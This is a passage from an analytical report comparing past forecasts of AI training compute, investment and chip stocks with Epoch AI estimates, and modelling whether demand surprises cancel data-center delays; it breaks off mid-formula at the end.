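In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record for the largest site to stall. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to reach about 1.1 million H100e in July, and no other site looked likely to be much larger before the second half of 2027. In November, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 as the largest. It expects the record to return to its trend around the end of 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana should each have more than 3 million H100e. Neither had any chips running in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks future sites are more likely to open late than early. A four-month delay, like the one in New Jersey, would push both into 2028.

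## How published forecasts of AI compute performed

Financial analysts forecast revenue and spending. Researchers who study AI progress have forecast the computation used for a single model, total investment, and the world's stock of AI chips. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

### Training compute and algorithms

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, a report that tried to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the human brain, and then asked when AI companies could afford that much. Tom Davidson published an updated model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Both forecasts depend on growth in "effective compute":

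effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation better methods save. If it doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computation.

In 2025, John Crox checked forecasts by Cotra and Davidson against Epoch AI's data. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the two forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 30% a year but which grew about 200%. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

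The computation used in the largest training runs was forecast to grow about 2.8-fold a year, but it grew 3.6-fold, about 1.3 times the forecast rate. Over five years, the error in computation compounds to a factor of about 4 and the error in algorithms to a factor of about 65. Part of the extra computation came from longer training runs, which neither model accounted for. A company that trains a model for six months instead of three uses twice the computation without buying more chips.

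In the original online version of Davidson's model, effective compute grew only about 2.5-fold a year, so calling the forecast "close" is generous. Most of the growth in physical compute in that version came from companies devoting a larger share of their chips to training, so even there the error was partly about how companies would use their hardware. Neither forecast is good evidence that hardware supply tends to exceed expectations.

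Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate to about 30% because researchers had been working on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, while AGI might require progress on several problems at once. The adjustment made the forecast worse, although the reasons for it were sensible. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

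When Crox put Epoch AI's faster growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's forecast date for AI that could automate the whole economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only after Crox also lowered the estimate of how much computation such AI would need, on the grounds that existing systems could already automate some AI research.

### Total investment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It estimated worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion that year and extrapolated the trend to about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

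Spending in 2026 has been well above that forecast. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' AI capex for the year at nearly $700 billion, which gives a forecast ratio of about 1.4. Some of that money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about twice Aschenbrenner's figure.

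Aschenbrenner's forecast of the growth rate was closer. He expected investment to rise 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2026. The four largest cloud companies spent a total of $251 billion on capex in 2024, and their July 2026 plans imply about three times as much in 2026. Spending in 2026 may therefore be above his forecast more because his starting figure was low, or his definition of AI investment was narrower, than because growth was unexpectedly fast. Other estimates for 2024 were higher than his. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) put that year's spending on AI data centers at $270 billion.

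Aschenbrenner still did much better than the analysts. At the start of 2025, more than six months after his essay appeared, their consensus implied only about $314 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026. His forecast for 2027 also looks plausible now, since analysts expect the largest cloud companies alone to spend about $1.1 trillion that year. But he is only one forecaster, and his essay might be less famous if the boom had ended in 2025.

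### The world's stock of AI chips

Romeo Dean's forecast, published in April 2025, is the most useful one to check because it is measured in H100e and Dean explains each step. He wrote it as background for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid development of superhuman AI. Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

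Dean splits the growth into two parts. Each year, chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and the total area of AI chips produced grows 1.65-fold. Production requires wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean thinks wafers are very unlikely to limit production before 2028, so the forecast depends on packaging and memory.

TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected that demand for its high-bandwidth memory would grow at the same rate. Both had reportedly expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024. Dean expected them to beat their plans and double output each year. But newer chips need more difficult packaging and taller stacks of memory, which can lower the share of usable parts and force changes to production lines. Dean therefore divided the growth rate by 1.2:

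2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.65

Dean adjusted the forecast up for an expected surprise and down for difficulty. These adjustments almost canceled out, so projected production growth was close to the rate the suppliers had announced.

The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates. The "running" column assumes that each chip starts working three months after its sale. The figures for the end of 2026 are projections that assume sales in 2026 will be 2.5 times those in 2025.

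| End of year | Dean, millions of H100e | Epoch AI, sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 (estimate of the past) | 1.6 | – |
| 2024 | 8.5 (estimate of the past) | 6.7 | about 5 |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 | about 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 52 (projection) | about 41 (projection) |

For the end of 2025, the ratio of outcome to forecast is 1.11 if the outcome is chips sold and 0.89 if it is chips running. If chips start running six months after they are sold, only about 12 million were running, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Dean wrote of "available" compute but built the forecast from chip production, so chips sold are the closer match. By that measure the forecast was slightly too low, though Epoch AI's numbers are too uncertain for an 11% difference to mean much.

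The two series define H100e slightly differently. Dean uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI counts only 8-bit operations. The difference rarely matters, because a chip usually performs twice as many operations per second when each operation uses half as many bits.

Which chips are counted matters more, at least in the early years. Dean includes every chip with at least about a quarter of the H100's performance, whenever it was sold. Adding the older chips missing from Epoch AI's early totals would bring its 2023 figure to perhaps 2 million, still half of Dean's. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but it expects the effect to be small.

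How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on when it is checked. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e looked too high against the incomplete January 2026 total of just over 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

#### Growth was faster than the forecast

Dean forecast that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was nearly right mainly because it started from too large a stock. If Dean had applied the same growth to Epoch AI's starting estimate of 6.7 million, the forecast would have been about 14 million, and the ratio for chips sold would have been 1.4.

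Comparing annual production avoids most of the problem with the starting stock. Dean estimated 5 million H100e for 2024, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate, and forecast 11 million for 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is about 13 million, or 1.18 times Dean's forecast. That error is sizable because a quarter of the year had already passed when Dean made the forecast.

Without the cut for manufacturing difficulty, projected production would have grown 2.7-fold (2 × 1.35), to 13.5 million H100e. That is very close to the actual figure, which suggests the cut was unnecessary in 2025. But this is only one year of evidence, and part of that year's growth came from Nvidia selling fewer of its weakened H20 chips, which is unrelated to packaging. TSMC's own figure for packaging growth, just over 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, lies between its earlier plan and Dean's assumption of doubling.

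Dean's forecast was wrong about wafers, which were already scarce by January 2026. It assumed that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer output in 2023, so that even annual doubling would take no more than about 40% of it by 2027. The starting share may have been too low. AI processors brought in around a ninth of TSMC's revenue from advanced chips in mid-2023. That revenue includes older 7-nanometer chips, and a share of revenue isn't a share of wafers, but a wafer share anywhere near a ninth would leave room for far fewer doublings.

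Two other errors, both large, canceled each other. Dean assumed that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would spend the $320 billion in total that they had planned in early 2025, but they spent $416 billion, 30% more. Dean also expected AI servers to rise from about 44% of their capex to 57%, but the estimated share going to AI chips, a narrower category, didn't rise that year. Dean therefore forecast that the four companies would add 8.4 million H100e in 2025. The estimate worked out earlier from capex and chip prices, which also includes Oracle's purchases, was 7.7 million and probably too low, so the forecast was reasonable.

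*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Progress across all the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The review also cites a separate survey in which forecasters underestimated leading AI companies' combined 2025 revenue by a factor of about two. Their error on revenue, a measure of demand, was much larger than Dean's error on chip supply.

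Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 will probably be too low if it is measured against chips sold. The projection of 52 million sold is 1.3 times the forecast, while the figure of 41 million running is about equal to it. Sales would then have to grow only about 1.5-fold in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million, much less than they have grown in recent years.

#### A lower estimate from Nvidia's share price

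Another way to forecast compute is to ask how many chips Nvidia must sell to justify its share price. One such estimate, made after Dean's forecast and partly as a check on it, used analysts' consensus for the first few years. Analysts expected Nvidia to have $250 billion of sales by 2027. The calculation assumed that GPUs would make up 92% of those sales, at an average price of $18,000, and that Nvidia would have 80% of the market:

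$250 billion × 0.92 ÷ $18,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16 million GPUs

On these numbers, Dean's forecast of 60 million H100e produced in 2027 seemed hard to reconcile with Nvidia's value.

Nvidia has already passed the consensus sales forecast of $250 billion, with revenue of $303 billion in the four quarters ending in July 2026. If revenue in each of the next two quarters only matches the July quarter, the total for fiscal 2027, which ends in January, will be about $370 billion, 1.5 times the forecast. If the forecast was meant for calendar 2027, the error will probably be larger.

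The chip count also looks too low. In 2025, an H100e from Nvidia cost about $18,000, so the estimate works out to roughly 16 million H100e. The world bought about 13 million in 2025. Reaching only 16 million in 2027 would mean growth of 11% a year, and 2026 sales are almost certainly above 16 million already.

The method becomes nearly useless for later years. Its range was 15 million to 250 million GPUs for 2030, and 30 million to 30 billion for 2035. Nvidia's share price reflects expected profits, and the same profits can come from very different numbers of chips. Investors could value the company highly because they expect it to keep its monopoly and sell fairly few chips at high prices, or because they expect an enormous market in which competition pushes prices down.

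### Longer lead times

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that compute growth would soon slow. Investors don't know what a much larger AI system will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the returns from each before paying for the next. Each stage is also slower to build than the last, because larger investments run into constraints that take longer to remove.

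| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

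From these estimates, Edelman and Ho concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time. Edelman and Ho assumed that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year, based on the rise in annual compute spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

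The five-year difference is larger than it first seems it should be. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. The date reaches 2035 only if the delays accumulate, with each stage waiting for the one before it. At 2.2-fold growth, the original trend takes 5.3 years, and each of those years covers 0.34 of a tenfold increase. If every stage is lengthened by all the lead time added so far, the total is roughly:

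5.3 + 0.34 × 5.3<sup>2</sup> ÷ 2 ≈ 10 years

This reconstruction is simplified, but it gives the same date as the essay. It also shows that most of the extra delay disappears if investors approve the next stage before the previous one opens.

Edelman and Ho acknowledged this. Investors could use better benchmarks to judge what a model will be worth before companies deploy it, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Construction can also be much faster than usual. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Edelman and Ho thought each tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times, which would put the trillion-dollar cluster around 2032 by the calculation above. Still, they were confident lead times would grow.

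The essay covers a company's total compute. Training runs could keep growing at the old rate, about fivefold a year, for another year or two if companies devoted a larger share of their chips to training.

The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion, one of its examples. That already looks too pessimistic, because Epoch AI now estimates around the end of 2027, though the two dates may refer to different stages of construction.

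#### Compute growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

The slowdown hasn't yet appeared at the companies the argument was about. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that leading developers use, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic rent. OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its data centers' power capacity.

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity, GW | OpenAI's compute, H100e |
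|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million |

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

Against these figures, Dean's forecast for the leading AI company performed much like the one for the world's chips. Dean estimated OpenAI's compute at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and forecast that the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, which gives about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. This is well within Epoch AI's range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, but Dean started from a figure about 20% above Epoch AI's and underestimated OpenAI's growth, which was 4.5-fold.

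Compute spending has kept rising quickly in 2026. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion from July to September, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Edelman and Ho had assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year before any slowdown.

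Anthropic may have planned for too little compute. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI, in an April 2026 memo to investors, said its rival's caution about buying compute looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it was promoting its own much heavier spending. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace few companies could have planned for, and it soon signed several large deals for more capacity.

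One of those deals shows why the data don't refute the lead-time argument. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic could expand without waiting for a new building, but the deal added no chips to the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share.

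Investors have also been more willing to pay than Edelman and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI compute. However, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June that combined cash capex at the cloud companies that own most of the hardware (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to use savings or raise outside money, and investors' caution would matter more.

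OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute for long. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% of the total within five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry builds chip factories, data centers and power plants. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the world's AI capex to more than double every year.

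## Whether the surprises cancel a discount for delays

Anyone projecting the world's total AI compute has to decide whether unexpectedly high supply offsets projects that open late.

### The surprise needed to cancel a delay

When compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a delay of *d* years divides the amount due by *g*<sup>*d*</sup>. If buyers also ordered *u* times as much as the forecast, the two errors combine:

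compute that arrives ÷ forecast = *u* ÷ *g*<sup>*d*</sup>

The errors cancel when *u* = *g*<sup>*d*</sup>. Taking logarithms gives the longest delay that a surprise can cover:

*d* = ln *u* ÷ ln *g*

Cloud capex provides an example. In Vanguard's series it was $154 billion in 2023, and analysts expected growth of about 20% in each of the next two years. They made the second of those forecasts only after seeing the 2024 results, so compounding the two is an approximation of what they would have said at the start of 2024. It gives about $222 billion for 2025. The companies spent $416 billion, so *u* is 1.88. With *g* at 2.5, the growth rate Epoch AI reports for quarterly additions since 2024:

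*d* = ln 1.88 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.69 years

A surprise of that size offsets a delay of about eight months. The compute coming online would be 1.19 times the forecast if everything arrived six months late, 1.08 times with the average delay of 220 days that ERCOT measured in Texas, and 0.75 times if everything arrived a year late.

The surprise offsets less delay if the forecast is made a year later. Starting from 2024 spending, 20% growth gives a ratio of 1.38 to 1.44, which covers a delay of only four or five months. A six-month delay would then leave about nine-tenths of the forecast.

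Each month of delay matters more when growth is faster, so a surprise of a given size offsets fewer months. Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2024 was at least 2.3 times what analysts seem to have expected in January 2023, the largest annual surprise of the period. At growth of 2.5 times a year, that surprise would offset almost 11 months of delay. But the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and at that rate the surprise would offset less than six months. A boom raises both *u* and *g*, so a large surprise offsets less delay than it seems to.

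For the same reason, *g* has to be the growth that actually occurred. A forecaster who expected 20% more spending and the usual 30% improvement in computing power per dollar would have used 1.56 for *g*, and would have thought a six-month delay reduces the year's compute by 20%. With a *g* of 2.5, the same delay reduces it by 37%.

### From dollars to chips

In the example, *u* is in dollars and *g* is in H100e. Combining them works only if a dollar bought as much computing power as the forecaster assumed. If prices turned out 25% higher, spending 1.88 times the forecast would buy only 1.5 times the forecast computing power, which would offset a delay of five months instead of eight.

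Prices matter most for 2026. The cloud companies' July spending plans were about 1.4 times the consensus from the previous December, which would cover a delay of more than four months. But Microsoft's figures suggested that component prices might have raised the cost of its equipment by about 25%. If other companies faced the same increase and analysts had allowed for none of it, the plans would buy only 1.12 times as much equipment as analysts expected, enough to cover a delay of six weeks. Some analysts had probably expected part of the increase, so the true ratio for equipment should be between 1.12 and 1.4.

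From 2023 to 2025, the error ran the other way, because AI chips took a growing share of capex and each H100e became cheaper. Applying that 1.56 growth rate to the 1.3 million H100e sold in 2023 gives a forecast of 3.2 million for 2025. Actual sales were about 13 million, roughly four times as many, which would offset a delay of a year and a half. But this forecast is hypothetical, and the surprise is so large because the forecast ignores both the shift of budgets toward AI and the published specifications of Nvidia's next chips.

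A published forecast is a fairer test. In April 2025, Dean expected the industry to produce 11 million H100e that year. Actual production was 1.18 times that forecast, enough to offset a delay of about two months. A six-month delay would have reduced production to 0.75 of the forecast, and a one-year delay to 0.47, so by this measure the surprise is much too small to cancel a typical discount.

The H100e ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI says most of its 90% confidence intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. If the world total were that uncertain, Dean's ratio could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.77. At the low end, there would be no surprise to offset delays, and at the high end, the surprise would offset more than seven months of delay. The total is probably less uncertain than the individual estimates because some of their errors should cancel, but a shared error in Nvidia's prices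 would not cancel.

### The baseline decides the answer

The table applies the formula to several forecasts of 2025, with *g* at 2.5 throughout.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio | Delay covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capex, 20% growth from 2023 | $222bn | $416bn | 1.88 | 8 months |
| Cloud capex, 20% growth from 2024 | $289–301bn | $416bn | 1.38–1.44 | 4–5 months |
| Nvidia data-center revenue, fiscal 2026 (consensus, early 2025) | $188.6bn | $193.7bn | 1.03 | Under 2 weeks |
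| H100e produced (Dean, April 2025) | 11 million | About 13 million | 1.18 | 2 months |
| H100e sold, repeating 2023's fourfold growth twice | 21 million | About 13 million | 0.6 | None |

The Nvidia and H100e rows are better evidence than the capex rows for projecting compute in 2025, because capex also pays for buildings and for equipment that won't produce compute until later. Little in the Nvidia and H100e rows would offset a delay.

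The last row extrapolates from one year of growth, which is a poor method, but it still shows that the supposed surprise depends on which forecast is used. Chip sales in 2025 were far above what capex forecasts implied and far below what the 2023 trend implied.

#### A trend in installed compute

A debate about when AI would be able to do most remote jobs raised the question of whether a trend needs a discount for delays at all. Habryka hosted it in *AI Timelines*, with Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. Erdil thought Kokotajlo's early date left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law is basically the planning fallacy, which applies to forecasts that imagine a series of steps. He said nobody would look at a graph of Moore's law,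 the steady growth in transistors per chip, and halve its slope to allow for delays.

Kokotajlo is right that a constant delay requires no discount. If every data center opens six months late, the curve of installed compute sits six months to the right of the planned curve and has the same slope, so extending the observed curve gives the right answer. The observed trend also includes past surprises, so a forecaster who raises it because spending keeps beating the consensus counts those surprises twice.

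A trend needs a discount when delays are getting longer. If the wait between sale and operation rose from three months to six and stayed there, installed compute would end up about 20% below the extended trend. If the wait keeps growing, the growth rate falls, and the lead-time argument that Edelman and Ho made for Epoch AI can apply to a trend in this way. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. An extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase would lower growth to about 1.9-fold a year, even if the delays didn't accumulate.

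Most public trends, including Epoch AI's figure of 2.5, measure chips sold. They already reflect past delays at Nvidia and TSMC, but not the time chips spend waiting for a building or power. A forecaster estimating operating compute still has to apply a discount for that wait, but only once.

#### A list of announced projects

The planning fallacy distorts forecasts made by listing projects. In an exchange in davidconrad's *All of davidconrad's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo named civil engineering as the sort of work it applies to, and building a data center is largely civil engineering.

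The discount should be smaller than the headline share of late projects, however. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), the schedules of late 2025 projects spilled over into 2026, where they add to that year's openings. Suppose 26% of each year's capacity opens exactly a year late, and the amount due grows 2.5-fold a year. Each year then gets 74% of its own projects plus the previous year's late ones:

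0.74 + 0.26 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 0.84

The loss is 16%, not 26%. If half of all capacity slipped by a year, the loss would be 30%. (Putting the average delay of 0.26 years into the offset formula gives a loss of 21%, so the formula is slightly too harsh when some projects are very late and most are on time.)

The list also needs an addition for projects that nobody has announced yet, and the addition should be larger the further ahead the list looks. Large data centers usually take at least a year to build, so a list for the coming year is missing little except sites that the compiler overlooked, while a list for four or five years ahead is missing most of what companies will build. The plans that Texas utilities reported for data centers in 2030 grew from 29.6 to 78.0 gigawatts in one year. If ERCOT's two percentage cuts for projects with only an officer's letter applied to the whole later list, 21.5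 gigawatts would remain, nearly three-quarters of the earlier list before any discount. One year of new announcements therefore made up for most of a very severe discount, at least in reported plans.

#### The analysts' consensus

The consensus forecast for cloud capex was too low for 2024, 2025 and, most likely, 2026, so it needed raising. But actual spending already reflects some delays, since late projects pushed spending at Meta and CoreWeave into the following year. A forecaster converting capex to operating compute should therefore discount only for delays that come after the money is spent. Discounting for each project's full delay would count part of it twice.

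Spending that slips from 2025 into 2026 can also make 2026 beat an old forecast. When that happens, the delay caused the surprise, so the surprise is not a reason to reduce the discount for delays.

### Cancel, keep or estimate separately

The best argument for letting the errors cancel is that buyers respond to delays. A cloud company that expects a fifth of its capacity to be late can plan 25% more than it needs and still meet its target. If one building is late, the company can lease space elsewhere or send the chips to a site that is ready. Demand has also repeatedly exceeded plans. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company keeps building what it considers an aggressive amount and then finds profitable uses for more. This is good evidence of strong demand, but a shortage of compute also means that supply hasn't caught up.

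Dean's forecast comes closest to applying this position. Dean adjusted it upward for chip production, then downward by nearly as much. But the downward adjustment was for harder manufacturing rather than late buildings, and Dean didn't propose it as a general rule.

The surprises do not generally cancel a discount for delays, because the two errors depend differently on the forecast horizon. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, while a data center's delay depends on how long it takes to build and has little to do with how early someone forecast it. A data center due in 2030, for example, may not break ground until 2028. Participants in Habryka's debate disagreed about how to allow for delays in AI timelines. Kokotajlo wanted to add about three years for unexpected trouble, while the reply was that trouble should multiply the time remaining unless there was a strong reason to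 think otherwise. For hardware, the dependence of delays on construction time is such a reason.

| Horizon | Surprise if capex keeps beating forecasts by 37% a year | Compute relative to forecast after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| 2 years | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| 3 years | 2.57 | 1.63 |

The 37% is the yearly error that compounds to a factor of 1.88 over two years. At these rates, the errors cancel only at a horizon of about a year and a half. The third row is an extrapolation that assumes analysts are wrong by the same amount every year, and there is little reason to expect that.

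#### Keeping the discount

The surprises of 2023 and 2024 relied on idle factories and on capacity that TSMC and the memory makers could take from other products. If that spare capacity is gone, delays will continue with nothing to offset them. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) make the strongest case that it is gone in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers chip supply but doesn't discuss forecasters' discounts. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which until recently made mostly phone and PC chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang estimate that AI will use just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't install more equipment until it has built more cleanroom space, and they expect the company to fall short of demand for two years.

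Memory makers have also lost a reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and its higher profit margins used to make up for that. But ordinary DRAM is so expensive in 2026 that its margins have approached or passed HBM's.

The article also estimates that if a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, or roughly 3.5 million H100e at 2.3 H100e each. If the computing power sold in 2026 is 2.5 times that of 2025, the extra chips would add about 11%, enough to cover a delay of six weeks. Moving 5% of the wafers would cover about a week. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging.

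This argument is persuasive about the size of future surprises, but less persuasive that they will stop. TSMC raised its 2026 revenue forecast by about 11% between January and October while its advanced lines were full. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but in July Wei said packaging was limiting his customers' growth. If specialists can misjudge the main bottleneck within four months, nobody should be very sure that supply can't surprise forecasters again.

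Anyone who keeps the discount because they expect scarcer wafers to slow growth should also make it smaller. Dean expects wafer limits to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips still improve 1.35-fold a year, compute production would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a six-month delay would reduce a year's additions by 23% instead of 37%.

#### Separate estimates and a wider range

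The remaining option is to estimate *u* and *d* separately and carry the uncertainty in both into the result. This avoids assuming that two unrelated numbers match. It also lets surprises raise the projection as well as lower it, whereas a delay discount alone can only lower it.

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster thinks buyers will order 1.2 times the baseline, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.8, and that projects will be six months late, with a range of zero to twelve months. At 2.5-fold growth, the central projection is:

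1.2 ÷ 2.5<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 0.76

If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range runs from 0.41 to 1.40 times the baseline. That range includes both full cancellation and a discount larger than a six-month delay would justify.

A range that varies more than threefold may be too wide to act on, for example when a company is deciding how much power to contract for. The inputs here are also made up, and a real forecaster would struggle to justify the range for *u*. Still, a narrow range would need evidence that the 2023 to 2025 record doesn't provide.

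### Demand surges lengthen queues

The calculation above treats surprises and delays as independent, but a surge in demand can cause delays. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 200 on order, so a new customer waits two years. Orders then rise from 100 a year to 150. If the factory doesn't expand, the backlog reaches 300 after two years and a new customer waits three. Demand is 1.5 times what the factory expected, but a one-year delay at 2.5-fold growth leaves:

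1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6

A customer who can't find a transformer elsewhere would have less compute than planned because everyone, including that customer, wanted more.

The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, gives transformer delivery times of 24 to 30 months before 2020 and up to five years now. This exaggerates the change, since it compares a typical wait with the longest one. AI also isn't the only reason for the shortage, because the American grid depends heavily on imported equipment. But developers want to finish a data center in less than 18 months, so even with the older delivery times they would have to order transformers before committing to a site.

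Demand can cause delays in less obvious ways. Customers turn to newcomers such as DataOne, the developer in New Jersey, when experienced builders are fully booked, and a supplier may rush out a difficult new product when chips are scarce. Latitude Media reports that a quarter of the 140 projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed how they would get power, which suggests that some developers announced dates before securing it, even though power takes the longest to obtain.

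It is harder to establish whether delays have grown with demand. Sightline Climate expected a larger share of projects to be late in 2026 than in 2025, but that is only a forecast, and most projects already under construction seem to be on schedule. If queues are getting longer, they may mostly be delaying projects that haven't started construction.

The link would also narrow the range, because large surprises would tend to come with long delays and weak demand with short ones, so the errors would partly offset each other. In the illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between surprises and delays changes the range from 0.41–1.40 to 0.49–1.17. The central estimate stays at 0.76, but most of the upside disappears. A forecaster who raises a projection because demand is strong should therefore also expect longer delays, and may end up close to the original figure.

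If the surprise is instead in supply, because TSMC or a transformer factory expands faster than expected, buyers get more equipment and wait less for it. Part of the 2024 surprise was in supply, as TSMC used idle capacity to triple its AI revenue. By 2026, most suppliers were at their limits, so a further surprise in demand was more likely to raise prices and lengthen waits.

### Total compute and one cluster's date

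Even a perfect cancellation would apply only to a total. In the two-year capex example, with a surprise of 1.88 and a six-month delay, the world's annual additions of compute would reach the forecast level about two months early, because the surprise offsets eight months of delay and the delay is only six. A particular data center would still open six months late, because extra chips at other sites don't speed up its chiller installation or grid connection.

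This makes no difference for many purposes. A company that serves a chatbot can spread the work over many sites and rent more capacity when one is late. But it matters for a developer that plans to train a model at a particular site on a particular date. Epoch AI notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, and splitting a training run among distant sites requires fast connections between them.

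Renting compute can make up for one developer's delays, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 did, but only if somebody has compute to spare. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialized AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that everything was already taken. Rental prices were rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old.

A forecaster might correctly conclude that total compute will meet the trend in 2027, then mistakenly infer that a 3-million-H100e campus due at the end of that year will open on time. The campus needs its own delay estimate, based on similar projects, and the total is no reason to shorten it. If total compute met the trend because demand surged, the resulting queues might even be a reason to lengthen the estimate.

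### Three years of one boom

The surprises from 2023 to 2025 share a cause, so twelve quarters of Nvidia results, three years of capex from four companies and repeated upgrades from TSMC are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. When demand for AI jumped after ChatGPT appeared, cloud companies raised their budgets, Nvidia sold more chips and TSMC filled its factories. A forecaster who underestimated that demand would have been wrong about all three.

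A standard formula shows how little such evidence is worth. If *n* forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are about as informative as this many independent errors:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

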